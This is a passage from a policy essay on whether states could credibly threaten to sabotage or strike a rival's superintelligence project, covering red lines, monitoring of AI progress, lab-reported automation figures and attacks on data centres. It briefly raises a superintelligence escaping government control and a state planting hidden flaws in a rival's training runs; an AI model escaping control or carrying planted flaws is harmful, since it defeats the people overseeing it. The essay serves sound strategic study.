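There is some evidence that beliefs about AGI affect what officials would recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, in a series of RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI, participants who thought it would give a first-mover advantage advocated a more aggressive response by the US government. That response would have required bypassing the government's usual processes. A more aggressive response need not mean an attack, and participants in an exercise do not face retaliation. Still, a government that could act in time only by bypassing its usual processes might well act too late.

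*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Policymakers who have no concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It might also be impossible to eliminate a rival's programme. And it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Unlike an invasion force on a border, a data centre looks much the same whether its AI is serving customers or designing a more capable successor.

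Yet *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* does not rule out war. The United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and states might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's leading AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. An explosion visible enough to convince leaders might also leave them very little time, which fits the arithmetic above.

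Uncertainty about AGI could make leaders either more or less willing to act, according to another RAND paper, whose abstract an Argentine military engineering school reposted as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*. Leaders might feel especially strong pressure to act because they could not rule out the worst, or they might refuse to take a great risk against a danger whose size and timing were unclear.

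### How likely is a Chinese attack on an American project?

Delaney considers the case in which the United States leads and China threatens. He breaks the forecast behind MAIM into three premises: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China then attacks or sabotages the American project, and the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. He gives the first a probability of about 70%, and each of the others about 60% if the earlier ones hold.

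He bases the first premise on the possibility that a small lead would grow rapidly once AI automates AI research. He thinks China will be watching closely, and that the process would probably take months or years, which is long enough to notice. But he reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models can be scaled up to superintelligence. Good spies would not entirely solve this problem, because Beijing could learn what an American laboratory is doing without knowing where it will lead.

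The second premise again rests on the commitment problem. China could not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage, and states will run large risks to protect their sovereignty. Delaney weakens this argument slightly by pointing out that a state able to defeat anyone might still lose a lot by doing so. The United States could have a decisive advantage over China and still prefer to spend its resources on explosive economic growth, or worry about a few surviving Chinese warheads.

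He gives three reasons to doubt the second premise: China fears escalation, there is no clear red line, and striking a rival's civilian AI projects would be far outside normal international behaviour. But he notes that strategic thinking can change quickly, as mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. If China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American data centres would seem much less outlandish.

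The third premise depends partly on American politics. Delaney argues that American voters do not much want a decisive advantage over China but do want to avoid nuclear war, and that a negotiated slowdown would still give the United States most of what it wants. But hawks may see giving way as weakness, and Americans may suspect a bluff because China has issued many "final warnings" and then done little.

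Delaney multiplies 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 to get about 25%. He justifies this by treating the premises as largely independent, but multiplying doesn't require independence if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, as his are meant to be. Each 60% must therefore be estimated by assuming the earlier premises are true, which is hard to do in one's head.

He mentions one connection himself: China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to escalate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down, and that China has some idea whether it would. China has an 80% chance of attacking if the Americans would back down and a 30% chance if they would not. The overall chance of an attack is still 60%, but because China attacks mostly when it expects to succeed, the Americans back down in 80% of attacks. This raises the final estimate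 from 25% to about 34%.

China fears American superintelligence because it thinks superintelligence would be decisive, but a president who agreed would have more reason to press on, which would lower the forecast. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the related argument in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also imply a heightened risk of great-power war. Those assumptions are that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If they cut the chance of the Americans backing down to 40%, the final estimate would fall to about 17%. Delaney's reasons are therefore compatible with estimates from about a sixth to a third.

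The 25% is also not the chance that China would carry out a threat. Delaney counts the second premise as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so a failed attack would count against it. A threat that deterred the Americans from racing would also count against it, because China would then have nothing to attack. Delaney points out that this might happen if the Americans were sure that China would attack.

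The product of the first two premises in Delaney's estimate, about 42%, is the closest he comes to a probability that a state would be willing to act. This looks much higher than the low probability that Burdette and Demelash give. Much of the difference may come from definitions, because a cyberattack that set the United States back six months would meet Delaney's definition, but few people would call it a war.

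### Catching up, stealing or riding it out

In the attack condition so far, A can only attack or do nothing. A real government would have other options, and each makes an attack less attractive and the threat to attack less believable.

The most obvious is to build the same thing. Delaney thinks that China may expect to follow the United States closely enough to prevent a decisive advantage. Let *s* be the chance that A catches up in time to escape the loss, and assume that an attack would not change it. The benefit of attacking shrinks, and the condition becomes

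*p* × *q* × (1 − *s*) × *L* > *C*.

With the starting case's numbers, an even chance of catching up raises the threshold for *p* from 0.4 to 0.8. A leader facing a 50% chance of disaster would otherwise have gone to war, but now would not.

Epoch AI estimates that the United States leads China by some months, which at the present pace would leave China a good chance of remaining close. But that estimate compares published models, and the systems that matter most may be ones a company has not yet released. Even with an equally good model, China could have less power if it had too few chips to run the model widely.

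A lead of a few months could also grow much larger. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI systems take over the research, and its progress then becomes ten times faster while the follower's stays the same. Half a year later, the leader has made five years' worth of progress and the follower six months' worth, so the gap has grown to five years. The follower had a good reason not to attack until shortly before this happened, so this is another way a threat could become believable only when it was almost too late.

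Some states would also have a better chance of catching up than others. Delaney remarks that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading project, since Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. A Russian threat might therefore be more believable than a Chinese one, at least in terms of motive. If Burdette and Demelash are right about monopolies, trying to catch up is also dangerous, because the leader might attack the follower to stop it.

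A government that can't build a superintelligence may be able to steal one. The weights of an AI model, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in a file, and whoever has the file and enough chips can run the model. Delaney notes that if the country that is behind can keep stealing weights well into an intelligence explosion, the leader may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. Theft and sabotage require much the same access, so weak security at B's laboratories would make sabotage easier, but it would also let A's spies steal weights, which would be a better use of them. Stolen weights would still be of limited use to a country short of chips.

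A could also try to make itself harder to dominate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster during the transition, without trying to win the race or slow it. They want a more resilient AI ecosystem and better means of countering AI-enabled weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay written in reply to MAIM, also proposes resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, to replace threats of preventive war. A state that followed such advice would lower its own *L*, which would make any threat it had made less credible.

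All of these options work better against domination than against loss of control. If the danger is that nobody can control a superintelligence, a second country that rushes to build one or runs a stolen copy increases that danger.

### Would superintelligence defeat nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons give some states another reason to wait. In 1995, Fearon explained how a large shift in power could make war rational. He returned to the subject in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a paper in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues there that AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence, is unlikely to produce such a shift between nuclear powers.

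To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy its opponent's weapons in a first strike or build an almost perfect defence. Fearon doubts that AGI would make either possible. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks more or less at once, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. A plan with a thousand essential steps, each 99.9% reliable, would fail nearly two times out of three. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. A missile shield would face similar problems and would not stop weapons delivered by other means.

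His example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside those of the United States and China but whose nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. If American wealth cannot overcome those weapons, he sees no reason why the extra wealth that AGI might bring would overcome China's nuclear weapons. Even brilliantly designed new weapons would take time, because people would still have to build the factories and train the troops.

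The two guests in an interview by Rodriguez similarly think that AI may well improve targeting, but that it would still be extremely hard to be nearly certain that a first strike would succeed. They worry more about cyberattacks that cut leaders off from their weapons. Fearon does not know whether a state with AGI could disable an opponent's military communications while protecting its own, but he thinks that doing so could greatly strengthen its conventional forces for a time.

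If he is right, a nuclear-armed state would lose less by coming second. If *L* were 40 in the starting case instead of 100, the threshold for *p* would reach 1, so attacking would never be worthwhile. If B has nuclear weapons, they also keep *C* high. A nuclear power that threatens another nuclear power's AI project therefore has less to gain from carrying out the threat and more to fear. A state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally lacks this protection if it comes second, though it may also have little ability to attack.

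Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the states bid with the risk of nuclear war. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, conflicts between states were more like wrestling matches, which the stronger side could expect to win. In an auction, how much each side cares matters at least as much as how strong it is. A could outbid B if A's leaders thought their country's survival was at stake and B's leaders saw only a valuable research programme. But B would be unlikely to race to superintelligence if it cared so little, and two states that both think their survival is at stake could keep raising the risk until they end up at war.

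Someone who expects superintelligence to transform everything will object that Fearon is guessing at the limits of a mind far beyond his own. He replies that if one may assume a superintelligence could do anything physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make no sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power. Fearon means this as a reason not to argue from that assumption, but Yudkowsky comes close to accepting the conclusion.

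Leaders may not follow Fearon's reasoning when they decide. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND emphasises that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. The collection's editors summarise his point as being that fear of a disarming first strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. So even a sound argument that superintelligence would not bring dominance weakens A's threat only to the extent that A's leaders accept it. B would need to know whether they had accepted it, and they would have good reason to sound unpersuaded even if they had.

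Fearon's argument also covers only one of the two fears. He writes that he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on goals of their own. A submarine fleet can deter a government that commands a superintelligence, because that government has cities to lose. It is much less clear what the fleet could be used to threaten if the superintelligence had escaped the government's control. A leader who feared that outcome could accept everything Fearon says about nuclear weapons and still want to attack. It might be easier, though, to show B's leaders the evidence first, since they would be among the victims if they lost control.

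## Could a state tell when to act?

The attack condition assumes that A's leaders can estimate *p*, the chance that B's project ends in domination or loss of control. To do so, they have to find out what is happening inside B's laboratories and work out what it means. If B thinks A can't do this well enough to recognise the decisive moment, it has little reason to fear a threat to strike then.

Cold War planners had clearer signals because they could watch for distinct events. Satellites could detect a missile launch, and seismologists in other countries could measure a nuclear test. AI progress has no comparable event. Large training runs have start dates, but companies start them routinely, and even the developers don't know in advance exactly what the finished model will be able to do. The usual proposed red line is the point at which AI systems speed up AI research, but Delaney calls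 even that "quite fuzzy and continuous".

### Steps too small to fight over

B can take advantage of this. Delaney imagines the United States slowly adding computing capacity and enlarging its training runs, without ever making a jump big enough to prompt China to intervene. In *Refining MAIM*, written for MIRI, David Abecassis compares this to the "salami slicing" familiar from Ukraine and Taiwan, where an aggressor advances in steps so small that none clearly crosses a line.

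The starting case from the attack condition shows why this can work. The loss was 100, an attack had a 50% chance of preventing it, and attacking cost 20. Suppose that *p* starts at zero and each of B's steps raises it by 0.05. Preventing one step is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 to A, far less than 20. A government that judged each step separately would never find one worth a war. It ought to judge the total danger instead, which passes the 0.4 threshold at the ninth step. But the ninth step looks just like the eighth, and A's leaders would have to explain to their allies and public why they had tolerated the first eight.

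Abecassis sees several difficulties with A drawing its line further back, at the ability to do autonomous research rather than its use. A model that is unusually good at programming will probably be good at AI research too, so ordinary commercial products would also cross the line. Developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be even at a narrow task, such as finding software vulnerabilities. And a model can improve a great deal after its main training, when developers train it further or add software that lets it work through long tasks. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance, partly by interpreting the hopes and worries of the developers it is spying on.

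### What can a rival see?

Even if A's leaders have settled on a line, they need to know when a rival has crossed it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough to know this. He worries about mistakes in both directions. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model architecture and do nothing until China had superintelligence. Arnold identifies four problems that make such mistakes likely.

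Governments may watch the wrong things. MAIM's proponents emphasise computing power, chips and data centres, which are relatively easy to see. Arnold thinks that new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient learning from data could matter just as much. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. He quotes a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The case doesn't show that there is a cheap, invisible route to superintelligence, because DeepSeek was catching up with American companies, which is easier than pulling far ahead of them. But American officials learned what R1 could do because DeepSeek published it, which a state pursuing superintelligence in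 secret would be unlikely to do.

Arnold's second problem is speed. Progress may come in spurts, and a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before its rivals clearly understood what was happening. The extreme case is the "fast takeoff" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014, which would take minutes, hours or days. No government could gather evidence, agree on what it meant and order an attack in that time. A government that expected such a takeoff would feel pressure to act on weaker evidence, and its rival would know about that pressure.

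The third problem is that the work is spread over many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States, some with several sites, and more in allied European countries. He thinks China can monitor its rival more easily, because security at American laboratories is remarkably poor. Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, but their close ties to the government and the country's strict counterintelligence make them hard to infiltrate. If he is right, a Chinese threat against an American project is more credible, as far as detection goes, than an American threat against a Chinese one.

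Counting laboratories may exaggerate this problem, though. Barnett and Scher think visibility is probably high now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. They are less confident about the future, because once AI systems can automate AI research, a state might break out very quickly even with limited computing power. Governments might then have to delete those systems to restore a safe margin, and Barnett and Scher admit that the deletion would be difficult to verify.

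The fourth problem is that spying on a rival can lead it to hide its progress. A spy who can check B's progress can often steal B's methods too, and B cannot easily tell which the spy came to do. B therefore has a strong reason to tighten its security, which leaves A knowing less. B might also spread false information to make its project look less advanced than it is. Arnold considers this rational for a state that wants to avoid sabotage, even though it would make the arrangement less stable.

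Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered Arnold and other critics in their September 2025 essay in AI Frontiers. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence and argue that the same dangers would exist if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a policy, since its critics have to compare it with a race in which states also have poor visibility into each other's projects. But it doesn't make the threat more credible, because B will discount a threat from a rival that cannot see what B is doing, whatever the cause.

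### Could a recursion outrun any response?

In a post on X that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks describes MAIM's main red line, an intelligence recursion, as a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects the recursion would take months to produce a superintelligence, and that rivals could notice and disrupt it in the meantime.

Abecassis replies that a recursion might go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Even if it were slower, a state that waited for one to begin would be reacting about as late as possible. He argues that little separates acceptable work from disaster, since a system that develops software on its own is a useful product, but the same abilities might soon produce a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. He thinks rivals would have to monitor each other more closely and respond more quickly than is practically achievable.

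Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they say would give rivals plenty of time. Whether it would depends on where in that range the actual time falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A takes two months to notice a recursion, one to confirm it and two to decide and prepare. If the recursion lasts two years, A has 19 months left to act. If it lasts six months, A has one month left, and if research has been going ten times faster than before, B has already made more than four years' worth of progress and its systems might be helping to defend the project.

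More openness would shorten the months A spends noticing and confirming. But Abecassis finds it circular to demand inspections under threat of sabotage, as MAIM proposes, because A needs the inspections to know whether B has crossed the line, and B has no reason to grant them unless it already believes A would know. A could escape the circle by making the refusal of inspection its red line, since a refusal is easy to observe. But A would then be threatening force over facilities that might be harmless. Abecassis considers a similar possibility, in which states threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, and notes that the other side has good reason to resist such blackmail.

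He would prefer red lines much earlier in the process, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Other states could feasibly monitor and interfere with these, though this would delay some of AI's benefits. But *p* is also lowest at that stage. A state is therefore often least likely to fight over the acts that are easiest to see, unless its leaders are already convinced of the danger, as Yudkowsky is.

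Hendrycks and Khoja accept that recursion may prove too close to superintelligence to be a usable line. In that case, they say, the same inspections and monitoring would let states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. The two sides are therefore quite close, and disagree mainly about whether threats can bring about the openness that clear red lines need.

### Does a red line have to be clear?

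Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the US power grid, which Hendrycks and Khoja take as a sign that rivals do not want to find out where the line is. They add that laws often rely on vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain what people do. But they think a threat to act on something as vacuous as "AGI" would not work.

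The power grid is a weaker example than it first seems. If hackers blacked out half the country, Americans would know it had happened, and the only uncertainty would be how their government would respond. With AI, a state would also be unsure whether its rival had done the forbidden thing. A rival gives up almost nothing by leaving the grid alone, whereas a state that stays well clear of superintelligence gives up economic growth and perhaps its military position. Rivals may also have spared the grid because they had little to gain from a blackout in peacetime, in which case the lack of attacks is little evidence that deterrence worked. And even with the grid, a rival could take smaller steps, such as breaking into the control systems and waiting there without turning anything off.

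In another comparison, Delaney notes that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. He argues that Russia is still deterred, since it would probably be bolder if it were certain to go unpunished. This comparison is closer to the AI case because Russia can test the line gradually. It also suggests that an ambiguous line can make a rival more cautious without stopping it. That might be very useful if the aim is to slow B down, but less so if a single success by B would be decisive.

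Ambiguity about when a state will attack can deter a rival earlier and better than a clear line would. Suppose that ten steps separate B from superintelligence and that A will attack at one of them, but B doesn't know which. B's first step then carries a 10% risk of an attack. The risk grows with each further step because fewer remain, and an attack is certain if B reaches the tenth. If A had openly named the tenth step as its line, B could have taken the first nine safely.

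Now suppose that B thinks there is an even chance that A is bluffing and will never attack. The first step then carries only a 5% risk of attack, and each safe step makes B more confident that A is bluffing. After nine safe steps B is about 91% sure of it, so the tenth step carries a risk of only about 9%. The vague line therefore deters B much less than it would if A's resolve were not in doubt.

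Hendrycks and Khoja would fill the gap with constant dialogue and, if that failed, with early and limited sabotage, from which B would learn that it had crossed a line. Delaney makes the same point about gradual escalation. Sabotage would correct B's belief that A was bluffing, provided that B recognised it as deliberate and understood its purpose. But A would still have to decide when to start the sabotage, so it would need at least a private threshold for acting.

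### Has anyone crossed the recursion line?

Recent figures from AI companies give some idea of how hard that decision would be. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its AI model, Claude, carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index is based on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

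Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Around 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. So the fleet of thousands of AIs that Hendrycks describes already exists, but it isn't doing fully automated research.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also in September 2026, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says that people still set its research priorities. Going by the companies' own descriptions, neither has started a recursion in MAIM's sense.

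A rival such as China could not easily tell from Anthropic's index when to act. If the threshold were fully autonomous research, a value of 26% would not cross it, and neither would 100%, as long as humans were still supervising. But at 100%, only that supervision would separate the company from a recursion, and the company could stop supervising without any change visible by satellite. A lower threshold would give more warning, but someone would have to explain why 25% justified an attack and 24% did not.

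How much AI-led work speeds up research also matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole can go. As a rough illustration, suppose the work Claude leads takes no time and everything else takes as long as before. Research would go about 1.35 times as fast if AI led 26% of the work, twice as fast at 50%, five times at 80%, ten times at 90% and twenty times at 95%.

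On this crude model, 26% is far too low to justify an attack, and most of the danger comes near the top of the scale. If the share kept rising by about 25 points every six months, which is only a guess, it would go from 80% to 90% in about ten weeks. A state that waited for a fivefold acceleration would therefore have about ten weeks to act before it became tenfold. The choice of measure also matters. If a rival had set its threshold at AI writing half of Anthropic's code, the company would have crossed it before the index existed.

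All these figures come from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic built its index from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to judge work done by AI is risky. Companies also have reasons to distort their numbers, since a high figure may impress investors and a low one may reassure regulators. If a high figure could provoke an attack, supervisors would have a strong reason to classify more of the work as mere collaboration.

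Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has already had extensive access to the company's private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain. The published version omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that it could help competitors.

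A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerns an actual red line, though one the company had set for itself. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had invited these evaluators in, but months later they could not say for certain whether it had crossed its own line. A foreign intelligence service would normally see less and have to decide sooner.

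### How much is an alarm worth?

A's leaders will therefore have to act on uncertain evidence, if they act at all. Suppose that before any alarm they put the chance that B is in its final sprint to superintelligence at 5%. Their intelligence services raise an alarm in 80% of real sprints, and also in 10% of cases where B is doing ordinary work. (These numbers are invented, like those in the attack condition.)

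In 2,000 situations like this one, B would be sprinting in 100, and 80 of those would set off an alarm. B would not be sprinting in the other 1,900, but 190 of those would also set off an alarm. Only 80 of the 270 alarms would be real, so an alarm raises the chance of a sprint from 5% to about 30%. If the services cut their false-alarm rate from 10% to 5%, there would be 95 false alarms, and the chance of a sprint after an alarm would be 80 in 175, or about 46%.

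If a sprint means certain domination, these percentages can stand for *p*. The threshold in the starting case was 0.4, so A would attack after an alarm from the better service but not from the worse one. But if only four sprints in five would end in domination, the 46% falls to about 37%, and A would not attack in either case. Suspicion can also make up for poor intelligence. If domination is again certain, leaders who initially put the chance of a sprint at 10% would raise it to 47% after an alarm from the worse service, and would attack. The threshold for a cyberattack with little risk of retaliation was only 0.1, so any of these alarms would be enough for that.

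A could also wait for a second alarm. With the worse service, a second alarm would raise the chance of a sprint from 30% to 77%, well over the threshold. But this holds only if the two alarms are independent, which they aren't if two agencies have both noticed the same shipment of chips. Waiting also takes time, which A might not have if the recursion is fast, and one in five real sprints would never set off the first alarm.

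B can do the same arithmetic. If it believes that A has the worse service and will not act on a single alarm, it may sprint, hoping to finish before a second alarm. If A attacks on every alarm, B faces an 80% chance of attack if it sprints and a 10% chance if it continues ordinary work, so it still has good reason not to sprint. If the service caught 60% of sprints but also raised alarms over 40% of ordinary work, sprinting would raise the chance of attack by only 20 points. B might then decide to sprint because it could well be attacked anyway.

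## Would an attack, or the fear of one, stop the project?

Most of the calculations so far use a 50% chance that an attack would work. Whether that is realistic depends on what A could destroy and how quickly B could replace it.

### What an attack could destroy

Data centres are the most exposed part of an AI project. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, with 2026 estimates for eleven frontier sites in the United States and China. Project Rainier, Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana, draws about 751 megawatts, roughly three-quarters of the output of a large nuclear reactor, and runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors. OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Texas draws about 295 megawatts. Nobody can hide such buildings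 or empty them quickly, and fairly cheap weapons can reach them, as Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the Gulf showed in March 2026. Older data centres could not take over the work without being rebuilt, because racks of AI chips need much more power and cooling.

Chip production is even more concentrated. TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, relies on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, has ever built them, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. The essay predicts that China won't make large numbers of its own chips until the early 2030s, even if the United States keeps enforcing its sanctions poorly. Experienced builders could presumably rebuild a chip factory faster than China can catch up, but rebuilding would still be slow.

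Attacking chip production would be an awkward way to stop B. The most important factories are in third countries, so A would be starting a conflict with them as well. If A were China, it would also hurt its own chip supply, since AI Futures Project expects China to keep relying partly on smuggled chips. A might not need to attack at all. Hendrycks and Khoja say in their AI Frontiers essay that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But B could keep using the chips it had already installed, and near the end of a project those might be enough to finish it.

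Model weights are much harder to destroy, because B can keep copies in as many places as it likes. A strike on a data centre would leave B with its model but fewer chips to run it on. Algorithms are equally easy to copy, and Wildeford and his co-author Delaney point out that research on them depends less and less on any particular building. Delaney lists attacks on researchers as a possible measure, but thousands of people at many companies have the necessary skills. So an attack can't put B back to where it was some years earlier, because B would still know what had worked and would mainly need new machinery to do it again.

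Sabotage could also make B distrust its own models. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden flaws in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use its models for sensitive military work, and without such work it would be hard to gain a decisive advantage. A false claim would take China almost no effort, but the Americans would probably take it seriously only if they had already found a real flaw.

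Analysts disagree about how vulnerable this makes a project. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier development is vulnerable today. They disagree partly because they have different attacks in mind. A would have to hit many sites to cripple B's whole AI industry, but perhaps only one or two to interrupt B's largest training run.

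### How long would the delay last?

Few of these authors say how much time an attack would gain. The Maryland and Sandia model has no numerical simulation, as Help Net Security notes, so it doesn't estimate any delay. Delaney defines his threshold as six months, but doesn't derive it from the damage any particular attack would do. He does say that high-altitude nuclear explosions could damage power grids and electronics, setting AI development back by years. That would be a nuclear attack on the whole country, so B might well not believe the threat. Neither Delaney nor Hendrycks and Khoja estimate the delay from a cyberattack alone or from a conventional strike on a few data centres.

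As an invented example, suppose that B has 100 units of computing power and that its total would double every year. A destroys 90 units, but new chips keep arriving as planned. B is back to 100 units after about eleven months. Without the attack, it would have reached 400 units in two years. It now gets there less than four months late, because each year's deliveries are so large compared with what it lost. If A also stopped all deliveries for two years, B would reach 400 units more than two years late. To cause a long delay, A must therefore cut off B's chip supply or keep attacking new data centres as B builds them. Either would look much more like a war than a single strike does.

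B's government could also take chips from other companies. If the project had 20% of the country's chips and A destroyed them all, the government could give it half of the remaining 80%, which would be twice as many as it had before the attack. Moving the work would take time, and the businesses that lost their chips would object, but the government could probably override their objections after a foreign attack.

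These estimates may understate the damage if an intelligence recursion has begun. AI systems would then be doing the research, so B would lose most of its researchers when it lost the chips they run on.

The value of a delay depends on what A does with it. In the attack condition, an attack succeeds if it prevents domination or loss of control, and a delay doesn't do that by itself. Suppose B is six months ahead and the attack sets it back nine months. A is now three months ahead, and B has the same reason to attack that A had. If A wanted time to negotiate a common halt or to make AI safer, even one year might be very valuable, but B's leaders would be reluctant to cooperate after being attacked.

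### Burial, dispersal and air defence

B could reduce the damage from an attack by preparing for it. Karl Mueller of RAND discusses ways to do this in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. B has to pay for most protective measures in advance, even if no attack comes. Protecting only part of the project may also be almost useless, because A can attack whatever B left exposed.

Burying a data centre is the most obvious way to defend it against missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that this is practical, because the largest data centres take up so much space and give off so much heat. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site like Project Rainier has to get rid of about 751 megawatts, which would be harder from a bunker. Wildeford and Delaney think that a sufficiently motivated military project might go underground anyway. Burial would not protect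 against hackers or disloyal employees.

Dispersal means splitting the work between many smaller sites, so that A has no single building to aim at. B could put some of them in allied countries, which would make an attack more dangerous for A. Wildeford and Delaney think that advances in distributed computing may make dispersal feasible, though they don't estimate what it would cost. Chips that work together on one model must keep exchanging results, and they may have to wait for each other when they are far apart. If this slowed B by a quarter, a two-year project would take two years and eight months. A would have gained eight months, more than Delaney's threshold, without attacking anything.

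Air defence would help most against a small attack. A could respond by sending more missiles, but B might mistake a large salvo for the start of a general war. So even if A restored its chance of destroying the target, it would have to expect worse retaliation.

These defences do little to deter attacks when the attacker has little to lose. Mueller points out that making an attack unlikely to succeed deters a rival only if it would lose something by attacking. If A would lose very little by launching a cyberattack, A may as well try it even when it will probably fail.

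Analysts also disagree about whether protection is provocative. Mueller thinks most ways of protecting an AI industry give a state little new offensive power, so they shouldn't make a rival feel much less secure. Frelinger and Mueller therefore recommend a more resilient AI ecosystem as a way to deter conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja, like the MAIM paper, treat hardening as provocative. The answer depends largely on what A fears. Burying a data centre changes little if A fears B's army, but if A fears the AI inside, burial takes away A's means of stopping it, and A may decide to strike while B is still digging.

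The US government could not simply order any of this. Private companies own most of the infrastructure, and Mueller expects them to resist measures that make them less efficient unless they see the need.

### Why B might carry on anyway

B may not stop even if it is sure that an attack is coming and would do serious damage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that halting would be about as bad for B as being attacked, since it loses its programme either way. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the objection in order to answer it.

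B might prefer being attacked to halting, because attacks can fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing to superintelligence without interference is worth 60 to B, halting is worth 0, and A is certain to attack if B races. If the attack has a 50% chance of success and does no other harm, racing is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30, so B races. To stop B, A has to inflict further harm, such as damage to the rest of B's economy or the danger of a wider war. If that harm amounts to 20 whether or not the attack succeeds, racing is worth 30 − 20 = 10, and B still races. If it amounts to 40, racing is worth −10, and B halts.

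A more reliable attack would also help stop B. With the lower cost of 20, B would stop if the attack succeeded more than two-thirds of the time, so hardening matters even if it only slightly reduces the attack's chance of success.

The example assumes that B has no doubts about A. With a cost of 40, B gets 60 if A doesn't attack and expects −10 if A does, so it stops only if it thinks an attack is at least 86% likely. The intelligence service in the earlier example missed one sprint in five, so even a government that attacked on every alarm would attack only 80% of sprints, too few to make B stop. The exact threshold isn't meaningful, but when the prize is large, B will always have to be very sure of an attack before it stops.

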